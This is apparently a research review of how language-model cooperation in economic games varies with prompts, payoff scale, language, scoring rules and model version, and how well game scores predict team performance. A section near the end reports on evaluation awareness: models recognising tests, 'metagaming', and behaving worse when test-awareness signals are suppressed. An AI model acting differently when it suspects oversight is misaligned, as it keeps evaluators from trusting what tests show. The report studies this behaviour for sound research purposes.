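In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that GPT-4's behaviour changed. They confirmed that the June version ignored the instruction to think step by step, and they warn that such changes can break products built on a model. Chen and colleagues later added a task in which GPT-4 had to count numbers with a certain arithmetical property. On this task, a researcher could report either a large drop or a slight improvement, depending on whether the prompt included that instruction. Accuracy fell from 83.6 to 35.2 per cent with the instruction, but rose from 27.0 to 32.0 per cent without it.

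### Refusals, long answers and new formats

A cooperation rate measures behaviour rather than ability, but a program still has to read each reply. If a new version words its replies differently, the measured rate may change even if the model makes the same choices. The new version may also refuse to answer. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 an opinion survey, it answered 97.6 per cent of the questions in March and 22.1 per cent in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions.

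Suppose that an old version makes 100 decisions in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where J means cooperate and F means defect. It chooses J 60 times and F 40 times, and the program reads every reply correctly. The new version gives these replies:

| Reply from the new version | Number |
|---|---|
| Clearly chooses J | 36 |
| Clearly chooses F | 32 |
| Chooses J, then explains why it rejected F | 12 |
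| Reaches the output limit before naming a letter | 12 |
| Refuses to play | 8 |

A person reading the replies would find 80 choices, 48 of them (60 per cent) cooperative. When the new version makes a choice, it therefore cooperates as often as the old one. But the reported rate depends on how the program handles the other replies.

| Scoring rule | Cooperation rate | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
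| Read choices correctly, exclude the rest | 60% | 0 |
| Read choices correctly, count the rest as defection | 48% | −12 points |
| Read choices correctly, count the rest as cooperation | 68% | +8 points |
| Take the last letter mentioned, exclude the rest | 45% | −15 points |
| Take the last letter mentioned, count the rest as defection | 36% | −24 points |

Excluding unreadable replies gives the correct cooperation rate only if the 12 unfinished replies would have split in the same way as the others. If the model writes more before it cooperates than before it defects, the output limit removes a larger share of the cooperative choices, and the measured rate is too low. Raising the limit solves that problem. Refusals contain no choice, so researchers should report them as a separate outcome.

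Excluding whole games is riskier than excluding single replies. If each reply has a 2 per cent chance of being unreadable and one unreadable reply excludes a whole ten-round game, the study loses about 18 per cent of its games. An average across models can also hide one model's high failure rate. If one of 25 models gave unusable results 20 per cent of the time and the others never did, the overall rate would be 0.8 per cent.

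Errors of that size could not explain the largest reported changes. GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6.3 per cent of the time in Affonso's games. Even if a fifth of its games had been missing and it had cooperated throughout them, its rate would have been about 25 per cent, half that of GPT-4o Mini.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) prompt the model up to three times for a reply their program can read. If all three attempts fail, they record a defection, so unreadable replies can only lower the measured cooperation rate. They set a limit of 2 per cent on such cases in each run. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the only model with complete records, all 40,000 replies were readable at the first attempt.

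### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Han and colleagues tested the effect of multiplying every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same number. This should make no difference to a player that cares only about the payoffs. If every payoff is ten times as large, each option is still better or worse by the same proportion, and defection is still the dominant strategy.

Two copies of a model played ten rounds as suspects under interrogation and had to keep their penalties low. Each got 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. They also used five languages and told each copy either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The five main models played 10,000 games in total, split equally among the conditions.

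| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest | Range across the ten factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 points |

The ranking also changed, with Grok 4.20 the least cooperative of the five models at a factor of 0.01 and the most cooperative at a factor of 1. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because when the researchers repeated four of the conditions with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, its rates differed from the first run by at most 3.8 points. The opponent's behaviour cannot be the main cause either, since Grok's first moves, made before it had seen any play, varied by 76 points.

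These ranges compare the highest and lowest of ten results, so they exaggerate the effect of a typical change of units. Much of the variation came from fractional penalties such as 0.02 and 0.06. Across the four factors from 1 to 10, no model's rate varied by more than 10.4 percentage points. Two studies that both use small whole numbers are therefore less likely to disagree because of their units than a study in points and a study in fractions of a dollar.

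Han and colleagues do not know why the models respond to scale. The number format alone is probably not the cause, even though fractions are rare in descriptions of rewards and might look unfamiliar. Writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed Gemini's rate by only about 1 point.

### Languages and assigned roles

Translating the prompt also changed which model cooperated more. At the original payoffs, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more than Claude Haiku 4.5 in English (86 per cent against 44), French (55 against 37) and Vietnamese (50 against 26). Claude cooperated more in Chinese (69 against 49) and slightly more in Arabic (51 against 47).

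The wording of the goal, rather than culture, may have caused this reversal. The Chinese and Arabic prompts described the payoffs as penalties but then told the model to maximise its reward. The ranking was the same in all three languages with consistent instructions and reversed in these two. Han and colleagues kept the inconsistency to match earlier experiments, and they treat the five prompts as different tests rather than exact translations.

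The assigned roles had even less predictable effects. With factors of 0.1 or below, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. With larger factors, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when called cooperative, as expected. Qwen3 did the opposite at every factor, cooperating 7 per cent of the time as a "cooperative" player and 80 per cent as a "selfish" one. Han and colleagues suggest that the interrogation story is ambiguous, since a cooperative suspect might help the police instead of a partner in crime. If so, it would be a mistake to interpret Qwen3's 7 per cent as hostility.

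Many of the same researchers had run a smaller study with FAIRGAME, a software framework for testing language models in games. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played in English and Vietnamese. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers multiplied the penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10. As the penalties shrank, GPT-4o defected more, Mistral Large defected less, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern.

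They also tested a public goods game in which three copies of a model each contributed 10 points or nothing. All three models usually contributed more when the project paid a higher return. Among models told to be cooperative, contribution rates were up to 29 percentage points higher in English than in Vietnamese. GPT-4o had the largest gap, while Mistral Large contributed about equally in both languages.

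The curves for the public goods game average only six to ten runs per condition, so the exact size of these gaps is uncertain. The paper also contradicts itself about which strategies each language encourages. The main text associates Vietnamese with constant defection, while the appendix associates it with unconditional cooperation. The 2026 study is better evidence because it has far more games and equal numbers in each condition, but it uses the FAIRGAME prompts, so it is not an independent check on them.

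### Stories about friends and business partners

In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) found that the story framing a game influenced how models played it. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 four one-round games, each with five stories. The players were heads of state at a summit, chief executives, industry leaders discussing environmental rules, colleagues competing for a promotion, or friends seeking a compromise. Each model played every combination of game and story 300 times.

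GPT-4 usually defected in the prisoner's dilemma, but it always cooperated in the story about friends, whatever the game. The same story made GPT-3.5 somewhat more cooperative, but it still mostly defected. The two versions would therefore appear to differ much more in a story about friends than in one about business partners. Akata and colleagues found that cover stories made no real difference to GPT-4's play in the repeated game, so the effect depends on which story researchers choose. The story about friends may also have changed the model's goal. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain its choice, it described benefiting the friendship as its ultimate aim.

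GPT-4's choices also depended more on the game than GPT-3.5's did. In a harmony game, where even a selfish player does best by cooperating, GPT-4 always cooperated. GPT-3.5 often defected, and in one explanation it treated 2 points as more than 3. Some of its defections may therefore have been arithmetic errors, and a later version could cooperate more by avoiding them, without becoming more generous.

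### Comparing prompt effects with version differences

The next table sets the prompt effects found by Han and colleagues and by Huynh and colleagues beside the version differences in Affonso's study.

| What changed | Difference in cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Version: Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash | 48.5 points |
| Version: GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 44.0 points |
| Version: Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.5 points |
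| Version: Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 points |
| Assigned role: Qwen3 235B, selfish or cooperative | 73 points |
| Payoff size: Grok 4.20, lowest to highest rate | 63.6 points |
| Language: GPT-5.4 Nano, English or Vietnamese | 36 points |
| Language: public goods game, largest gap | 29 points |
| Payoff size: Claude Haiku 4.5, lowest to highest rate | 8.1 points |

Changing the prompt can alter results by as much as the largest reported differences between versions. All the versions in Affonso's study received the same basic prompt, with whole-number payoffs and no assigned role, so the wording could have favoured one version only if the versions responded to it differently. GPT-5 Mini did defect far more than GPT-4o Mini under those conditions, but it is not known whether it would also do so with other prompts.

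Comparisons across studies are less secure, because a different story or payoff scale could by itself produce a gap of 20 or 40 points.

### Two prompts and two versions

If a new wording lowers every version's cooperation rate by 20 points, the gaps between versions and their ranking stay the same, so a researcher could use either wording to compare them. If the wording instead lowers one version's rate by 20 points and raises another's by 10, the gap between them changes by 30 points and the ranking may reverse. Statisticians call this an interaction between prompt and version.

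In Han and colleagues' data, interactions with the model explained much more of the variance in average cooperation rates between conditions than effects shared across models did. Language by itself explained 1.5 per cent, while the interaction between language and model explained 17.0 per cent. For payoff size, the figures were 5.8 and 17.9 per cent.

Han and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which allows a comparison of two versions from the same tier. The rates below are calculated from their published figures for each model's average rate and the difference between the two roles. These rates are for the original payoffs and combine all five languages.

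| Role in the prompt | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are cooperative" | 98.1% | 89.4% | −8.7 points |
| "You are selfish" | 28.9% | 65.4% | +36.5 points |
| Average of both | 63.5% | 77.4% | +13.9 points |

A researcher who used only the first prompt would report that the new version had become slightly less cooperative, while one who used only the second would report a large increase in cooperation. The average change of 13.9 points is correct for an equal mix of the two prompts, but it doesn't match the change under either one.

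The interaction is the difference between the two changes: 36.5 − (−8.7) = 45.2 points. Without an interaction, the selfish role would have lowered both versions' cooperation rates by 69.2 points. Gemini 3.5 would then have cooperated 20.2 per cent of the time as a selfish player, and the rate in both rows would have fallen by 8.7 points.

The change in direction here probably arose because the new version follows the assigned role less closely. The two roles were 69 points apart in Gemini 3.1 and only 24 points apart in Gemini 3.5, and the difference was similar at all seven of the other factors from 0.25 upwards. A prompt that pushes both versions close to 0 or 100 per cent can shrink the gap between them because little room is left, but that cannot explain a change in direction.

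Averaged over the two roles, Gemini 3.5 cooperated more than Gemini 3.1 in all five languages at the original payoffs, by 9 to 24 points. It also cooperated more at all ten payoff sizes, by 5 to 25 points. The increase is therefore fairly robust to translation and payoff size, but it depends on the assigned role.

Measuring an interaction takes more trials than measuring a simple difference with the same precision, because an interaction combines the chance errors of four rates instead of two. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 10-point difference between two versions takes 384 trials in total. Detecting a 10-point interaction takes 384 trials in each of the four cells, or 1,536 in total.

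A researcher who only wants to check the direction of a change can divide the trials among many wordings. If two versions were equally likely to score higher under any given wording, the same version would score higher under all ten of ten wordings in only about one in 500 studies.

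## Whether models respond to the game or recognise the test

Changing the game itself, rather than just rewording the prompt, helps to show whether a model responds to the incentives at all. The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks and web pages, and developers train language models on much of that text. A model may defect because it has worked out that defection earns more, or because it has learned that defection is the standard answer, and its move in the standard game does not show which. If a new version recalled the standard answer more readily than the old one, its cooperation rate in that game would fall, but it might treat a partner in an unfamiliar situation just as the old one did.

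### Changing the game to test for recall

The simplest check is to change the payoffs. Suppose a researcher takes the standard prompt, in which J means cooperate and F means defect, and swaps only the lone cooperator's 0 points and the lone defector's 5. Picking J now earns more than picking F whatever the other player does (3 points instead of 0, or 5 instead of 1), but the text still looks like a prisoner's dilemma.

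| How the player chooses | Standard game | 0 and 5 swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Works out what earns it the most | F | J |
| Recalls that rational players defect | F | F |
| Always cooperates | J | J |
| Wants the highest total for both players | J | J |

The swap exposes a model that only recalls the textbook answer, but it cannot separate a model that cooperates by habit from one whose choices depend on the pair's total payoff. To tell those two apart, the researcher would have to vary how much the player gives up by cooperating or how much the pair gains.

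Another approach is to use games that are not in any textbook. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) trained models on payoff tables generated afresh at every step, so there was nothing to memorise. Reordering the options or rescaling the payoffs barely changed the trained models' answers, as expected of a model that calculates. *CHBench* (2025), a benchmark of strategic reasoning, combines four classic games with 11 random ones. It dismisses the worry about memorisation, arguing that a classic game is a whole class of payoff tables, not one table that a model could have seen. This is not very reassuring, because a model could have memorised a rule that covers the whole class, such as "defect in a prisoner's dilemma".

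Changing the partner's strategy does not fully show whether a model is responding to the game or recognising the test. When Singh and colleagues did this in the middle of a game, the models changed their own play within a few rounds, so they were not repeating a single memorised move. But a model that had memorised tit-for-tat, which is about as famous as the game itself, would also adapt.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models they tested were reasoning, partly because earlier tournaments cannot have included games against other language models, and partly because the models had different styles. Different styles are weak evidence, since training by different developers could lead models to recall different strategies. Gemini 2.5 Flash provided stronger evidence when it almost stopped cooperating in games that were likely to end soon, but a model could have learned the rule of thumb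 that short games call for defection.

Changing the payoffs can show whether a model is reasoning about the game or applying the rule of thumb. Against a grim-trigger opponent, a selfish player should cooperate if the chance of another round is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is one half with the usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1). If T, the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, drops to 4, the threshold falls to one third. At a 40 per cent chance of another round, a selfish player should therefore defect in the first game and cooperate in the second. A model that only classes the game as short would make the same choice in both.

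Some recent models have passed a test of this kind. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment with similar opponents, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro began cooperating at lower levels of similarity when the reward for mutual cooperation rose, roughly as the calculation predicts. But Han and colleagues found that multiplying all the payoffs by the same number changed how often models cooperated. Neither careful calculation nor recall of a standard answer would produce that result, so these two explanations probably don't cover everything models do.

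### Qwen 2.5 in 360 settings

The most detailed argument for recall comes from Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Teo tested one family of open models, Qwen 2.5, in 360 combinations of settings. These covered six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, five temperatures, two degrees of compression and three ways of framing the task. They included both base models, which have only learned to predict text, and instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to follow requests.

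The first of Teo's two games was a one-round guessing game called the beauty contest. Each of 18 players picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Economists classify the answers by depth of reasoning. Someone who expects the others to average 50 should guess 33.3, someone who expects them to guess 33.3 should guess 22.2, and so on down to the equilibrium of zero. People's guesses spread over several of these levels, with an average of about 37, but each model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature with almost no variation. That number is two thirds of two thirds of 100, so it may come from a textbook way of solving the game, which first rules out every number above 66.7 and then every number above 44.4.

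The second was a ten-round public goods game. Four players receive 20 tokens each round, and every token in the common pot pays each player 0.4 tokens. In the human data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose on average at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round.

To test whether knowing when the game ends affects contributions, Teo told some models that it had ten rounds and others that it had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round. The 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the end was uncertain, depending on the temperature. This is consistent with economic theory. If all four players contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens a round, for an expected total of 160. A player who keeps everything earns 44 tokens in the first round and, if the others then stop contributing, 20 in each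 later round, for an expected total of 124.

The game with an uncertain end lasts only five rounds on average, half as long as the fixed-length game, so the model did not contribute more there just because it expected more rounds. Smaller models and all the base models contributed about the same in both versions.

Teo then added a sentence to the ten-round game saying that this was the final round. A selfish player would contribute nothing at that point, and people usually contribute less. The largest model kept contributing its usual amount at every temperature except one, and Teo treats that exception as noise.

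Teo concludes that the models retrieve a response that fits the type of game and then stick to it. On this account, "uncertain end" brings up a more cooperative response than "fixed end", but the model never reasons back from the last round. Other explanations also fit the results. A model that contributes for the good of the group has no reason to stop in round ten. The instructions also asked for an amount without asking the model to think first, which makes backward induction harder. In the published example of the final-round prompt, the history shows only two of the ten rounds, so if Teo used the prompt in that form, the model received conflicting information about which round it was in.

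The lack of a decline is even weaker evidence. Teo also asked the models what they would contribute if the others gave a particular amount. The largest model raised its contribution by about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each extra token from the others, much as people do. But in the games it played with copies of itself, and if none of them starts to free-ride, a player that responds to the others has no reason to give less. Having the model play with a program that gradually cuts its contributions would show whether the model cuts its own as well.

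Varying the chance of another round would test the retrieval account more directly. With these payoffs, selfish players can sustain full cooperation only if that chance is at least 50 per cent. A model that responded only to the words "no fixed end" would contribute as much at 20 per cent as at 80. Teo tested only 80 per cent, and acknowledges that the findings describe the models' behaviour, not their internal computation.

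### The effect of instruction tuning

Instruction tuning affected the first contribution more than any other setting Teo varied. Teo reports a coefficient of −0.120 for base models relative to instruction-tuned ones, with each setting measured in standard deviations. The two kinds of model are two standard deviations apart, so instruction-tuned models opened about 0.24 higher, or nearly 5 of the 20 tokens, if contributions run from 0 to 1, as the standard errors imply. Model size had no significant effect on the first contribution, although larger models contributed somewhat less in later rounds.

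However, the two kinds of model also received different prompts. The instruction-tuned models were asked for a decision, while the base models had to complete a sentence beginning "Round 1: participant P1 places". That difference could account for part of the 5 tokens, but the study can't establish how much.

### What last-round defection implies

Some commercial models do respond to the last round. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation dropped to zero in that round. Teo suggests that models above 32 billion parameters may be able to use backward induction. If so, the retrieval account describes older and smaller models and should not be extended to the newest ones. But size can't be the only factor, because Claude Opus 4.6 showed no such drop.

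Defecting in round ten doesn't require backward induction either. A model needs only one step of reasoning, or one remembered fact, to see that nobody can retaliate after the last round. Full backward induction would lead to defection from the start, but Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated in more than half of ninth rounds. It may have been exploiting opponents it expected to keep cooperating, which would be sophisticated, or it may have learned that people defect at the end. So the drop in cooperation in round ten is evidence that models take their position in the game into account, but it doesn't show how.

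### Fixed and shuffled partners

Changing partners every round removes the main selfish reason to cooperate, since players cannot retaliate against someone they will not meet again. In a 2022 experiment, people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time over 100 rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with shuffled partners. In October 2026, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, by Raina Gao and Tristan Raffo, compared these results with those of five small open models.

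| Player | Fixed partner | Shuffled partners | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% | −27.6 points |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% | −5 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Phi-mini-MoE | 28.0% | 50.0% | +22.0 points |

Falcon 7B cooperated more than 87 per cent of the time with both fixed and shuffled partners, and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more with shuffled partners than with a fixed one. The last column is better evidence of whether a model responds to the situation than either cooperation rate. Phi's rate with a fixed partner almost matched people's rate with shuffled partners, but its cooperation changed in the opposite direction to people's between the two conditions.

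Good play alone does not explain the models' behaviour. The prompt told them to maximise their total points, and in the shuffled condition their opponent had no memory, so it could not retaliate. Qwen earned 300 points over 100 rounds, so its opponent must have cooperated every time. Qwen would have earned 400 points if it had always defected.

Still, the models may not have been deciding to cooperate. The cooperative option was always "Blue", and the prompt always listed it first. Qwen may have picked the first option every time, as some small open models almost always did in Akata and colleagues' experiments. The shuffled condition also removed the history of the opponent's moves, so it changed the model's information as well as its incentives. Gao and Raffo recommend repeating the games in independent runs and trying other prompts.

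These are all small models, and most evidence that models do respond to the horizon or the payoffs comes from larger ones. A newer version could therefore cooperate less with shuffled partners because it understands the situation better. Researchers would need to test both versions in both conditions to tell this apart from a general fall in cooperation.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

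A model can also recognise that somebody is testing it, whether or not it recognises the game. This is called evaluation awareness, and it matters because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. A student's homework question about the prisoner's dilemma involves a familiar game but isn't a test of the model, and a researcher can test a model with a game it has never seen. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task.

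The most common measure uses a second model to read the first model's written reasoning and flag any mention of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on 3,000 answers from each of six open models on a test of honesty. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and most of the remaining cases were weak or ambiguous. Because the measure misses awareness that a model doesn't write down, this result could mean that the models did not recognise the test or that they did not mention it.

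Researchers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) does this with 12 models and 13 benchmarks. The score (AUROC) is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored above 0.75. But the best way of asking differs between model families, and using the same questions for all families lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Two families could therefore appear to differ in awareness because the questions suited one better. Asking may also lead a model to consider that a transcript comes from a test when it otherwise would not have.

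The third method looks inside the model. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* (2025), Anthropic identified internal signals that respond to fake or suspicious content. When its researchers suppressed these signals, Claude mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases behaved worse. This is better evidence than the other methods can provide, because it shows that recognising a test can affect what a model does. Outside researchers usually can't repeat the experiment on commercial models because they can access them only through the developer's service.

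### Awareness across versions

Most of the recent evidence suggests that newer models recognise tests more often than older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested about 13 per cent of the time in Anthropic's tests, much more often than earlier Claude models. The news site Forkast reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had found more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5.

For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed about 54,000 internal coding tasks with two models and had each write a new final turn. GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8 per cent. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found rates of 41.1 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 in scenarios designed to tempt them into misbehaving. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reported more signs of awareness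 in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) and expects later versions to be aware all the time unless OpenAI changes course, but a few comparisons are not enough to predict that.

In OpenAI's other tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes showed more metagaming than GPT-5.6 Sol and sometimes less. Apollo's figure for GPT-6 Astra rose from 41.1 to 50.6 per cent when the model used its maximum reasoning effort, perhaps because longer reasoning leaves more room to mention a test. A rise in measured awareness between versions could therefore come entirely from a difference in reasoning settings.

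GPT-6 Astra had 53 per cent fewer serious flags for misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol in the replayed tasks. When OpenAI looked only at tasks in which neither model had mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57 per cent. Stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't account for the improvement, though unstated awareness still might.

### The effect on cooperation scores

No published study appears to link evaluation awareness to play in economic games, so its effect on cooperation scores is unmeasured. Anthropic suspects that Claude keeps its ethical principles more in mind when it recognises a test, which could raise cooperation. But a model that took the game for a test of strategic skill might defect more. OpenAI also warns that a model may act carelessly because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

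A new version of a model could appear more cooperative than the old one only because it suspects more often that it is being tested. Suppose that both versions cooperate 70 per cent of the time when they suspect a test and 40 per cent when they don't. If the old version suspects a test in 10 per cent of games and the new one in 50 per cent, their overall cooperation rates will be 43 and 55 per cent, a difference of 12 points.

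A prompt about points and the letters J and F looks so much like an experiment that most recent models may recognise it every time. If so, the gap between two versions could still come from how they react to a test, but not from how often they recognise one.

Affonso's models wrote out their reasoning before many of their moves. Researchers could use a monitor like OpenAI's to search this existing text for mentions of a test, then compare cooperation rates with and without them. That would only show a correlation, and it would miss any awareness the models didn't write down. With open models, researchers could also suppress the internal signals of test awareness during a game, as Anthropic did in its own tests, to see whether cooperation changes.

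## Whether game results predict behaviour in realistic tasks

A company that replaces one model version with another is more likely to have the new one share a budget, edit the same files as other agents or negotiate a price than play a prisoner's dilemma. A difference between versions in a game matters to that company only if a similar difference appears in such work. Affonso did not test whether the 25 models' cooperation rates carry over to natural-language tasks with real economic stakes, and calls for such tests.

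### Six games and a scientific report

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested whether open models' game results predict how well they perform in teams. The researchers, a different team from the one behind *Social Priors*, had 41 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters play six games and then work in teams on data analysis. Two groups of five copies of a model usually played five rounds of a game, and the researchers ran each game 50 times per model.

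| Game | What each player chooses, from 0 to 10 | Selfish or cautious choice | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Effort. Each player gets twice the lowest effort among all ten, minus their own | 0 | 10 |
| Common pool | Tokens to take from a pool of 100. The remainder triples and all ten share it | 10 | 0 |
| Common pool with sanctions | The same, but players can then pay to penalise members of their own group | 10 | 0 |
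| Collective risk | Tokens to give in each of ten rounds. If the total misses 100, everyone may lose their savings | 0 | 1 |
| O-ring | Units to take from a shared pool, at a personal cost, to improve the team's product | 0 | 6 |
| Public goods | Tokens to put in the group's project, which doubles them | 0 | 10 |

The paper gives the best contribution in the collective-risk game as about 1.25 tokens, which would be right for eight players, but the game has ten. None of the games is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game (the public goods game is the closest), so the study provides no direct evidence on the measures that Affonso and most of the other researchers used.

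Models did much better at coordinating than at holding back. They came close to the best outcome for everyone 64 per cent of the time in the weakest-link game, but only 2.4 per cent of the time in the public goods game and 0.5 per cent in the common-pool game. Some small models seem to have chosen high numbers whatever the rules, and a model that always answered "10" would look perfectly cooperative in the weakest-link game but perfectly selfish in the common-pool game. Models such as Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 1B put in nearly the maximum effort in the weakest-link game, took nearly the maximum from the common pool, and gave about nine tokens a round in the collective-risk game, where one would have been enough.

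For the realistic task, the same models analysed invented datasets about animal populations, faulty industrial sensors, medical biomarkers or the location of natural resources. Four teams, each with two or three copies of the model, worked in sequence. One prepared the data, one built a statistical model, one evaluated it and one wrote the report. They could run code, read one another's files, send messages and ask another team to redo its work. Every step cost credits from a shared budget worth $0.50 to $10, and if they ran out, the report stayed unfinished. Kumar and colleagues ran 17,388 of these projects under 3,473 combinations of model and conditions.

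GPT-5.4 mini graded each report for accuracy (whether it described the patterns that the researchers had put in the data), quality (whether its methods and statistics were sound) and completeness (how many of seven standard sections had real content). Grades from a second grading model, from Google, correlated closely with these for quality (0.88) and completeness (0.83), but less closely for accuracy (0.59).

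### Which games predicted what

The next table shows how the predicted grade changes, in points out of 100, when a model scores one standard deviation higher on one game measure and the same on everything else. Kumar and colleagues controlled for the conditions of the project, the model's size, whether it was a reasoning variant, and its scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge and mathematics.

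| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort, weakest link | +1.9 | −3.9 | −9.6 |
| More given, collective risk | +0.2 | +1.3 | −2.3 |
| More units taken, O-ring | −2.3 | −16.2 | −23.2 |
| More taken, common pool | −6.5 | +65.1 | +4.3 |
| More taken, common pool with sanctions | +2.0 | −52.0 | +31.1 |
| More given, public goods | −5.2 | +15.1 | −26.8 |

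All but one of the 18 associations have a 95 per cent interval that excludes zero, the exception being the link between the common pool and completeness. Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative disposition is a distinct property that general ability cannot explain. The controls support part of this conclusion. Models that followed instructions better wrote reports that were better on all three measures, but the game results still helped to predict the grades.

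More cooperative models did not consistently do better work. Models that gave more in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Models that put more effort into the weakest-link game wrote slightly more accurate reports, but those reports were less complete and of lower quality.

The O-ring result is the most consistent, but it is easy to misread. Players in the game contribute by taking units, each of which lowers their own score by one point and improves the team's product. The paper's conclusion, however, describes models that took more units as withdrawing from joint work. If all ten players take 6 units, both teams succeed and each player finishes with 14 points. If they all take 5, both teams fail and each player loses 5 points. If they all take 10, both teams succeed but each player finishes with only 10 points. Taking more units therefore helps up to 6 and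 is wasteful after that. The negative association between units taken and report quality could mean that wasteful models write worse reports, which would make sense when the teams share a budget, but it is not evidence that free-riding models write worse reports.

The two common-pool measures have very large coefficients with opposite signs for quality. This often happens when two predictors rise and fall together, because raising one coefficient and lowering the other then has little effect on the predictions. A model one standard deviation higher on both would gain about 13 points for quality, not 65. The positive coefficients mean that, among models that took equal amounts without sanctions, those that took more despite the sanctions wrote more accurate and complete reports. Kumar and colleagues interpret the contrast the opposite way, as a sign that responding to sanctions makes reports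 more accurate and complete.

The intervals are probably too narrow as well. A model's game scores are the same in all its projects, so the study's 3,473 data points come from only 41 independent models, an average of about 85 per model. The published equation has no term for other differences between models. If results from the same model had a remaining correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be about 9.4 and the margins of error would be about three times as wide. The weakest-link association with accuracy would then be indistinguishable from zero, but the O-ring association with completeness would still be clearly different from zero.

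One of the study's experiments more directly tests the link between cooperation in the games and performance on a realistic task. When the researchers prompted models to think about what the other players believed and wanted, the models played closer to the best outcome for everyone. The same kind of prompt made the science reports slightly more complete, by 2.3 points, but had no clear effect on their accuracy or quality.

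This may be because the science projects, unlike most of the games, did not reward agents for acting at the others' expense. No agent earned anything by using up the budget, so a selfish agent had no reason to behave differently from a generous one. The projects tested whether agents could be economical and build on one another's work.

A developer could still use the games to pick out a few models for the slower science project test, if the associations hold for models outside the original 41. A set of all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one science project, and about 20 repetitions gave a stable estimate.

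### Commercial models and successive versions

Kumar and colleagues left out commercial models partly because of cost and partly so that the graders would not judge their own reports. Open models also have published sizes, which the researchers needed as a control. The associations they found may not hold for GPT or Claude models, whose sizes are mostly secret and whose developers train them differently.

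The study also compares different models rather than successive versions. Even if larger O-ring withdrawals go with incomplete reports across the 41 models, an update that changes a model's withdrawals might not change its reports. The data include several generations of Gemma and Qwen, but the paper does not test whether their reports changed along with their game scores. Adjusted for size and mathematical ability, Gemma 4 played closer to the best group outcome than the average family, while Gemma 3 was about average. But the intervals for the two overlap, and the two largest Gemma 4 models worked under only 6 and 12 project conditions. The researchers have published their data, so others could at least try comparing generations for the smaller models.

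For commercial versions, the best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which reports on successive Claude models working together. In one experiment, groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. In the 80-agent groups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted by rarely editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on the same files and got their changes accepted.

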